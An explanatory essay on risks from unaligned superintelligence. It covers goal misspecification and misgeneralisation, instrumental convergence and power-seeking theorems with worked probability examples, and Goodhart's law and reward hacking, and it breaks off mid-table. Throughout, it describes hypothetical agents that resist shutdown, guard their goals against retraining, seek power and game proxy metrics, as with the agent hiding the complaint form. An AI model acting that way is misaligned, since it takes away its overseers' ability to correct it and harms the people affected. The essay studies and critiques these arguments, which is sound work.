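# Unaligned superintelligence: why it could be dangerous, what is known to be unknown, and how safety engineering can respond

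## What are an unaligned superintelligence and a known unknown?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, as far as researchers know. Such a system would be unaligned, or misaligned, if it pursued something other than what its developers intended. A known unknown is a hazard that people have identified but only partly understand. The behaviour of an unaligned superintelligence is a large known unknown, because researchers can describe several ways it might do harm but cannot say with any confidence how likely each is. Part of the difficulty is that developers do not write the behaviour of AI systems by hand.

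### How developers train a model and turn it into an agent

Present AI systems are built around a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, its weight, and together the weights determine the network's output for a given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how the weights get their values. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, images and other data. For text, the network predicts what comes next, and after a wrong guess an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more probable. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

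Engineers can score the predictions by a number called perplexity. If the network gave probability 1/4 to the word that did in fact come next, its perplexity on that word is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Over a text of n words, perplexity is the geometric mean of such numbers:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts (lower is better), but it does not show what the model will do with the knowledge behind its predictions.

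After pre-training, a network continues whatever text it receives, which is of little use to customers, so developers give it further training, called post-training. Some of this is more learning from examples, chosen for the intended task. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score, or reward, may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code works or a sum is right. Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. This uses more computing power each time the model runs, but it helps a good deal with hard problems.

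At this point the model only takes an input and returns an output. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with other software, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The software passes the model a goal, carries out the action specified in the model's output, feeds the result back in, and repeats. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines an agent as a computer system that "can plan and autonomously act towards achieving goals" with the tools it has. This matters for safety because an agent can do harm, such as deleting files, before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until a person acts on it. The same panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months,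 or growing roughly three- to eightfold each year.

### How far above people a superintelligence would be

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in whom they compare it with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted by Burden (2023) in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a much higher bar. Its superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem. Both definitions exclude systems like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person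 but does nothing else.

The lower bar is probably enough for most of these hazards, because a system that outdid every individual expert might already outplan the people supervising it. Neither definition makes a superintelligence all-powerful, and Genewein and colleagues note that physics and the theory of computation would still limit it. They also list advantages that any digital system has over a brain and that grow with computing power. For example, an operator can copy a program exactly, including everything in its memory, and run as many copies as the hardware allows. If the original had the wrong objective, every copy would have it too.

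AI systems in December 2026 are very capable but not yet superintelligent. In late November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, the company's model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, lists the announcement among the events of a single week, alongside rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory that Anthropic and OpenAI posted five hours apart. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program translated into another programming language in under two weeks, and an automated search that found and checked nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, by the United Nations panel's count. Still, Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman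 in many respects but "not yet general enough" to count even as human-level across the board. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, treats superintelligence as still to come. Experts cited by Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, think it could arrive as soon as 2027.

### Wrong objective, wrong lesson, plain mistake

An objective is the quantity that developers train or instruct a system to increase. Very often they cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a test score or a rating. For example, a rater's preference between two answers is a proxy for which answer is more helpful. The proxy can diverge from the real aim in more than one place.

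Suppose a company trains an agent to deal with complaints. The company wants customers' problems solved, but it rewards the agent for reducing the number of complaints. The agent makes the complaint form harder to find, and the number falls. Researchers call this goal misspecification, because the agent pursued the objective it was given but the developers had specified the wrong one. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), a study of safety engineering for systems such as self-driving cars, describes much the same thing as a "semantic gap" between the intended and the specified function. Rueß and Burton expect such gaps to widen as people hand over to AI systems decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement, which nobody knows how to write into a specification.

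Now suppose the company rewards the agent only when a reviewer confirms that it has solved the customer's problem. In every training case, a refund happened to solve the problem. Then a customer writes in about a heater that gives off sparks, and the agent refunds the price without mentioning the danger. This time the specified objective was sound, but the agent learned a different one, "pay refunds", which scored just as well on the training data and failed on a new kind of case. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. It can happen because training adjusts weights until they produce good scores, and more than one set of weights can do that.

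If an agent that has learned to solve customers' problems misreads an account number and sends the money to a stranger, it has made a mistake while pursuing what its developers intended.

One way to tell a mistake from a misalignment is to ask what would happen if the agent were more capable. It would misread fewer account numbers, but it would also find cleverer places to put the complaint form and pay out the wrong refunds faster. Improving an agent's ability therefore removes many errors but is not a general cure for misalignment. In practice the cases can be hard to separate, because bad refunds look much alike and the reason for each lies somewhere in the weights. Terminology can also obscure the difference. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which covers all of these cases.

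Alignment also depends on whose values are the standard. Burden calls a system aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system perfectly aligned with its developers can still do great harm if they intend it to. This is misuse, which calls for different remedies than misalignment.

### From speculation to safety engineering

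People worried about this long before anyone could build a capable system. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued, in a passage that Burden quotes, that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. This remained speculation for decades, and the astronomer Martin Rees placed two of its later champions, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. The argument became more precise in the 2000s, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that systems with almost any goal would develop the same "drives", such as preserving themselves and acquiring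 resources. Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer engineer at the University of Louisville, had meanwhile made the more practical suggestion that researchers treat the matter as a branch of safety engineering and worry less about teaching machines ethics.

Safety engineers have a settled vocabulary, which a frayed carpet on a staircase can illustrate. The carpet is a hazard, a potential source of harm, and the harm would be a broken hip. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity, so the same carpet poses almost no risk in an empty house and a serious one in a home for the elderly. A blown light bulb over the stairs is what Bengio and colleagues would call a risk factor, a condition that makes the harm more likely or more severe. Someone could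 use hospital records to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from the carpet. An unaligned superintelligence is also a hazard people can name, but there are no records from which to estimate its risk.

### The four combinations of known and unknown

In February 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, told a news briefing that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Rueß and Burton open their study with this remark. The remaining combination is unknown knowns, and the old house can again illustrate all four.

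| Combination | Meaning | In the house |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | People have identified the hazard and understand it | The frayed stair carpet |
| Known unknown | People have identified the hazard and do not fully understand it | Old wiring that no electrician has inspected |
| Unknown known | Somebody has the knowledge, and those who need it do not | The previous owner knew that the cellar floods and never told the buyer |
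| Unknown unknown | Nobody has identified the hazard | Radon, a radioactive gas, seeping into the cellar in 1920 |

The labels depend on whose knowledge they describe, and when. Radon in houses became a known unknown once somebody thought of measuring it, and it is now fairly well understood. In AI, whether a given model has learned the objective its developers intended is a known unknown. Nobody can give a current example of an unknown unknown, because identifying one would make it a known unknown. Unknown knowns are probably common too. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how companies develop their most advanced models, especially those used only internally, so a company's staff may know about a problem that no regulator has heard of.

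Some known unknowns may never go away. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even knowing its final goals. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Some predictions are still possible. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would play, but they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict some things about the systems they design, and concludes that safer AI is possible but completely safe AI is not. Ruling out completely safe AI requires a further premise, that nobody can guarantee safety without predicting every action. A good lock keeps out burglars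 whose movements the locksmith did not foresee, although a superintelligence might get around a safeguard in a way its designers had not considered.

Uncertainty also comes from two sources that call for different treatment, chance variation and missing knowledge, and study can reduce only the second. The next roll of a fair die is uncertain only because of chance. If someone has loaded the die in an unknown way, knowledge is missing too, but repeated rolls can reveal the odds more precisely. After n rolls, the typical error in the estimated chance p of a six is √(p(1−p)/n), so if p is about one in six, 600 rolls reduce the error to roughly 1.5 percentage points, though the result of the next roll remains uncertain.

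AI models show both randomness and missing knowledge. The software usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. A developer can measure how often this happens by repeating the test a thousand times, but repetition won't show what the model would do in a situation the test leaves out. A different test might, if somebody thinks of that situation. Rueß and Burton are most troubled by the situations that nobody thinks of. For example, no designer can completely specify the surroundings in which a self-driving car works. Its emergency braking system can assign a level of confidence to each car or cyclist it detects, but not to a kind of object that the designers left out of its model.

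## Why would a system without human motives seek power?

Some researchers think they can predict that a superintelligence would try to gain power, even without knowing what goal it had learned. By power they mean resources, freedom of action and protection from interference. Their argument rests only on the claims that intelligence does not determine what a system aims at and that power helps with almost any aim, so it does not assume that the system feels ambition or fear.

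### Almost any goal can go with high intelligence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For someone who saves money to travel, travelling is the final goal and saving is instrumental. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be paired with almost any final goal, and called this the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Route-planning software works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car. Similarly, a superintelligence could in principle devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

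Bostrom argues that a very intelligent system might never realise that counting sand is pointless, because it could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty allows people to grasp moral truths, if there are any. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, for instance by scheduling his dental appointments for Tuesdays. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

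The thesis is hard to deny as a claim about which goals are possible, but it does not show which are likely. Developers do not choose goals at random. A company that trains an agent to handle complaints will probably get one whose goals relate to complaints, even if they are not quite what the company intended.

### Why most goals call for the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expected any sufficiently advanced AI system to have "drives" to preserve itself, acquire resources and protect its goals from modification, unless its designers had taken explicit steps to prevent them. Bostrom, who calls the idea instrumental convergence, thinks "drive" is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return every year, though hardly anyone feels a drive to do so. They file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else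 they want.

Continued operation is the simplest case. A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off first. If the robot's plans take this into account, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if its designers assigned no value to its survival. A system with this reason can behave differently from one with a survival instinct. For example, a program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular copy, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal.

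An agent has a similar reason to guard its goal. Suppose an agent has learned the goal of reducing the number of complaints, and its developers plan to retrain it to solve customers' problems. After the retraining it would allow more complaints, so the change is a loss by the standard of its present goal. Bostrom lists exceptions here too. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises because others would then trade with it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* is sceptical of most of Bostrom's list, but it does find a bias towards preserving goals.

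Resources can be useful even for a goal that looks modest. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again, build a better measuring instrument, and test that instrument. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action does more for its goal, it never has a reason to stop. A designer could try to give it one by penalizing effort.

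A system does not need malice to seek power. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the chess program Stockfish as its main example. Stockfish takes an opponent's pieces and restricts the opponent's moves because doing so helps it win, not out of hatred. MIRI, which calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, compares the danger to people with the fate of crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without having anything against it.

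Cooperation can also be instrumental. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi has good reason to be helpful while people supply its electricity. Bostrom worries that it might one day be able to calculate more digits without them, and would then stop cooperating at once, even though its goal had not changed.

### A worked example with n outcomes

A simple example can quantify the claim that power helps with "most" goals. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads only to shutdown. The other offers a choice of n different outcomes. The agent's goal assigns each outcome a number, called a utility, and the agent chooses the outcome with the highest utility. An observer who knows nothing about the goal might treat the n + 1 utilities as independent draws from one continuous distribution.

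Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility. Shutdown is the best outcome with probability 1/(n + 1), so the probability that the best outcome lies behind the other door is

1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

With n = 3 this is 75%, and with n = 99 it is 99%. The shape of the distribution makes no difference.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the same count with Pac-Man. The player can die at once to a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so two thirds of the assignments favour staying alive, as the formula gives for n = 2.

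The calculation fails if the utilities are not independent. If the 99 outcomes behind the second door differ only in ways irrelevant to the agent's goal, they share a single utility, and the probability falls from 99% to 50%. The calculation also fails if the utility of shutdown comes from a different distribution than the others. For example, if the other 99 utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the developers fix the utility of shutdown at 0.99, shutdown is the best outcome with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%, instead of 1%. If they can fix it above 1, the agent always chooses shutdown. The 99% figure therefore reflects the observer's ignorance of the agent's utilities at least as much as it reflects the agent itself.

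### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this kind of counting to agents that act over many steps. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The world is in one of a finite number of states, the agent's action determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state, and each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

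They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and R(s) is the reward there, which the agent can no longer influence. V(s) is the greatest total reward obtainable from s onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, and its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can choose between two states and remain in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

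Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. They treat shutdown as a state that the agent cannot leave. For agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, they prove that at least as many of the reassigned versions favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up in shutdown. Strictly more versions favour avoiding shutdown if there are at least two other states where the agent could stay. This holds whichever reward function one starts with, so the theorem itself does not require goals to be random.

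A prediction does need an assumption about how likely the shuffles are, because "most shuffles" means "probably" only if they are about equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the state exactly and acts optimally, which no real system does in a complicated world. It does not cover the agent's effects on people either. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from others.

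Turner and Tadepalli later removed the assumption of optimality. They require only that a decision procedure be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to others. If every setting that leads to shutdown has n distinct rearrangements that lead elsewhere, then at least n times as many settings lead elsewhere. The result does not apply to a program that shuts down under every setting, because that program is not retargetable. Developers want agents they can direct to many different tasks, so useful agents are probably retargetable. But developers do not choose settings at random. The theorem would be more informative about real agents if training often missed the intended setting by a wide margin.

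### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how far the idea holds without assuming that agents collect rewards step by step. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

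Tarsney then considers a "random agent". An observer knows almost nothing about its goals, except that it prefers some outcomes to others. No pattern of utilities is ruled out, and swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely pattern. Tarsney defines "wider range" in four ways, which give different results when such an agent chooses between options A and B.

| Sense in which A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
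|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Chooses A more often than B |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, with room to spare in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers more than B once the outcomes in B have swapped labels | Chooses A at least as often as B |
| A offers more than B, with room to spare in every direction, once the outcomes in B have swapped labels | Chooses A more often than B |

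If a destroyed agent can do nothing, and a surviving agent could also choose to do nothing, survival normally gives the agent more power in the first sense and usually in the second. Resources such as money or computing power may also come close to giving it power in the second sense, because they help with so many things. Tarsney also shows that when an option gives more power by some margin in every direction, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get that power.

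Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and perhaps none of these comparisons applies to them. Tarsney proves that a better definition of power cannot fix this, because no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. One version of his example has ten outcomes. Option A lets the agent eliminate one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each.

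An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 11/12 from B. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, gets 1/9 from A and 1/4 from B. A protects the first agent from its one bad outcome, while B gives the second a better chance at its one good outcome, so which option gives "more power" depends on the agent's goal. An observer who does not know which kind of agent is more common cannot say which option an agent will probably take.

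The problem largely disappears when an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goal, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Such an agent would seek it unless its prospects were already very good or it had to give up a great deal to try. Instrumental convergence may predict little in a world of many strong rivals, where even the most powerful cannot hope for total control. A superintelligence is the system most likely to be able to gain near-absolute power, so the thesis is probably strongest for superintelligence, which nobody can yet test, and weakest for present systems.

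### From "useful" to "worth pursuing"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has built the best-known full argument from power-seeking to catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates its six premises, which concern the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
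4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

In Carlsmith's own version, the probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the conclusion. If each were 80%, the conclusion would have a probability of about 26%, and if each were 95%, about 74%. Small disagreements about the premises can therefore produce a large disagreement about the conclusion.

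Thorstad focuses on the support instrumental convergence gives to the third and fourth premises. He argues that the thesis conflates several claims. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue power, and a much stronger one is that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad do almost anything he wants, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

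Gallow argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something useful, because getting it may mean giving up something the agent values more. Being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he does not try to become one because he values his time more. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it first stopped to acquire resources.

The example with two doors can show how much costs matter. Let utilities be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the door with n outcomes cost the agent c in utility. The probability that this door is still the better choice is

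(1 − c) − (1 − cⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1)

With three outcomes and no cost, the probability is 75%, as before. A cost of 0.2 lowers it to about 55%, and a cost of 0.5 to 27%. Even with 99 outcomes, a cost of 0.5 lowers the probability from 99% to 49%.

Supporters of the thesis reply that the downsides of seeking power would be smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a downside is something the agent does not want, so nobody can call it small without assuming something about the agent's goals. This objection seems only partly right. A more capable agent should usually need less time and fail less often, whatever its goal. But harm to other people, the downside Thorstad has in mind when he declines to rob a bank, would not shrink with ability, and it is a downside only for an agent that cares about it.

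Gallow also tests the thesis by supposing that a superintelligent agent's desires are chosen at random. Besides the bias towards keeping its desires, he finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and another towards acts that give the agent more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. The last two biases he finds can conflict, because a plan with many later choices tends to be less predictable. When asked about a particular case, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

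The bias against chance may be less reassuring than Gallow thinks. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would favour plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions. An agent that shares the world with people might well reduce chance by leaving fewer decisions to them.

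### Would a superintelligence pursue goals at all?

All these results assume an agent that has goals and acts on them consistently. Gallow asks why a superintelligent system would be such an agent. Much technology performs tasks without wanting anything, and perhaps smarter technology could do the same.

MIRI replies that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A system that runs a large engineering project will meet obstacles nobody planned for. To finish, it has to change its plans while still working towards the same result, much as Stockfish adapts to its opponent's moves but keeps choosing moves that lead towards a win. This is all MIRI means by goal-oriented behaviour, which requires no feelings or desires. A person who interferes with the project is then an obstacle, just as a wall would be. Companies have a commercial reason to build such systems,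 because customers will pay for an agent that completes long tasks.

Another argument concerns consistency. An agent whose choices contradict one another can, in theory, lose out by its own standards, and Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that this creates pressure towards goal-directedness. Tarsney is more sceptical that such arguments show that a highly optimised agent must maximise expected utility. Experiments are needed to determine how coherent present systems are.

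MIRI's argument is persuasive for systems that can carry out long and difficult projects, but it supports a weaker conclusion than MIRI draws. An employee can work persistently on a building project for ten years and still obey the planning authority, because finishing the building lawfully can be the goal. Persistence makes a wrong goal more dangerous without making the goal more likely to be wrong. It also makes it more urgent to know whether the goal is wrong, since an agent that overcomes every other obstacle may be hard to correct.

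### From "worth pursuing" to catastrophe

Thorstad then examines the last step, the argument that misaligned agents would pursue power to a catastrophic extreme. He grants that some misalignment would be unsurprising, but a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. A catastrophe requires an agent that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that has other goals that can outweigh it.

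Thorstad doubts that ordinary failures of training would go that far. The standard examples are simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Language models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o, a model already well behind the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

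This is evidence that a model can recognise a monstrous plan, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do with a long task and real tools, as several incidents in 2026 showed. MIRI argues more generally that a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having the values those answers express. That is a fair reply, but it gives no positive reason to expect the system to have terrible goals.

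Thorstad's objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues are stronger. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that the system would try. And power in the theorem's sense is just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so an agent whose goal was to save the whales or benefit humanity would seek it too.

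He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either engineers could make agents safe by building Dreamland, or a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and this applies equally to ordinary shutdown.

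The trick seriously weakens the counting argument as a forecast, but it leaves the older, informal argument of Omohundro and Bostrom largely intact. An agent with parcels to deliver has no more use for Dreamland than for shutdown, since it can't deliver parcels from either. It resists because its goal concerns the outside world, which we can see without counting states.

Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling goals tells us little about an agent that has learned its goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Some shuffles of his values put robbery first, and adding blackmail and murder to his options makes the bad shuffles far more numerous, but none of this makes him more likely to harm her. Similarly, he thinks a superintelligence with a decent capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training data could reliably prefer being shut down to disempowering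 humanity.

This comparison is the right one, and it makes the dispute about training rather than counting. Thorstad has good values because of an upbringing among people and, one might add, because humans evolved as social animals. Whether training does as much for an AI system depends partly on how the system behaves under strong pressure to raise an imperfect score. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a report on AI systems capable of original science, predicts that training will fail at this, because training shapes behaviour only imprecisely and the scientific work would give the systems many chances to take irreversible, catastrophic actions.

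Thorstad is right that nobody has proved the last step. The arguments support a conditional claim, that an agent would probably seek near-absolute power if it pursued a long-term goal, gave little weight to people and could gain that power without giving up much. How likely developers are to build such an agent is an empirical question that the theorems do not resolve. MIRI's leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene forcefully and soon, which is much higher than these arguments can support. A far lower figure would still be alarming. Tarsney writes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about".

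## What happens when an imperfect objective is optimised very hard?

An AI system could also do great harm without seeking power, by using up whatever its objective leaves out. If a company rewards an agent only for reducing the number of complaints, nothing in the objective protects the customers, the staff or the company's reputation. A weak agent will do little damage and may even do some good, but the damage could grow as the agent gets better at raising its score.

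Economists know the problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Several mathematical versions go further than the slogan and specify when a measure will fail and how badly.

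### Whatever the objective leaves out

Suppose an agent divides 12 units of a resource among three goods, and the total value to people is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The first few units of each good add the most value, so the best split is equal, worth √4 + √4 + √4 = 6. Now suppose the developers can measure only one or two of the goods, and the agent maximises the sum of the square roots for those goods alone.

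| Goods the proxy counts | Split the agent chooses | Proxy score, compared with an equal split | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4, 4, 4 | 6 (unchanged) | 6 |
| Two | 6, 6, 0 | rises from 4 to 4.90 | 4.90 |
| One | 12, 0, 0 | rises from 2 to 3.46 | 3.46 |

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a very general result about optimising a proxy that omits some of what people care about. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources limit how much of everything the world can hold at once, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent's proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. Their first theorem is that if the agent optimises the proxy fully and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. If one were still above that value,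 the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the world would not have settled.

Reaching the floor need not be a disaster. In the example, the floor is zero units and true value never falls below 3.46. But for any level of utility u, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push people's utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. In their second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this guarantee holds exactly when, for every u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable.

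Replacing the square roots with natural logarithms shows the effect of a low floor. Logarithms suit a good that people cannot live without, such as breathable air. An equal split is now worth 4.16. If the agent counts only two goods and leaves 0.01 units of the third, its score rises from 2.77 to 3.58 while true value falls to −1.02. Taking the remaining 0.01 units would add less than 0.002 to the score, but true value would fall without limit.

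Optimising a proxy can raise true value before lowering it, so early test results can be misleadingly good. In the square-root example, if the world starts with 1, 1 and 10 units, its true value is 5.16. As the agent moves units from the third good evenly into the first two, true value climbs to 6 and then drops to 4.90, while the proxy score rises throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The pattern occurs whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

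In the model, every attribute competes for resources, which is not always true in reality. Healthy workers produce more, for example, so an agent that maximises a factory's output has some reason to protect their health, at least while it needs workers. The proxy in the model also never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they regularly redirect the agent towards the attributes that currently matter most. This works only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. It must also let them change the objective, which an agent that sought power might not do.

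An agent that partly shares people's aims does less damage. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees whose bosses can measure only part of their work. The agent gives weight λ to its evaluation and 1 − λ to what people want. Wang and Huang prove that, in their model, the result falls short of the best possible for any λ between 0 and 1, because the agent puts too little effort into qualities that nobody measures. In the example with three goods and a proxy that counts two, λ = 0.5 leads to a split of 5.33, 5.33 and 1.33 and a true value of 5.77, only about 4% below the maximum. With λ = 0.9, the true value is 5.13.

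Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If a fixed share of the pairs can each fail in a different way, and developers' spending on checks grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of the agent's work that developers check shrinks towards zero.

### Why the highest scores mislead

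A proxy can leave nothing out and still contain errors. In the statistical version of Goodhart's law,

proxy = goal + error

and someone who picks the option with the highest proxy score gets it partly for its real merit and partly for a lucky error. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected goal for an option with proxy score m is

m × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

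With equal variances, a proxy score of 4 means an expected goal value of only 2. This shortfall is disappointing but harmless, because raising the proxy score to 8 would still raise the expected goal value to 4.

This reassuring result depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose the options' true values are normally distributed with variance 1, and the only error is a bug that adds 100 points to the score of one option in 1,000, regardless of merit.

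| Options selected | Share that have the bug | Expected goal value |
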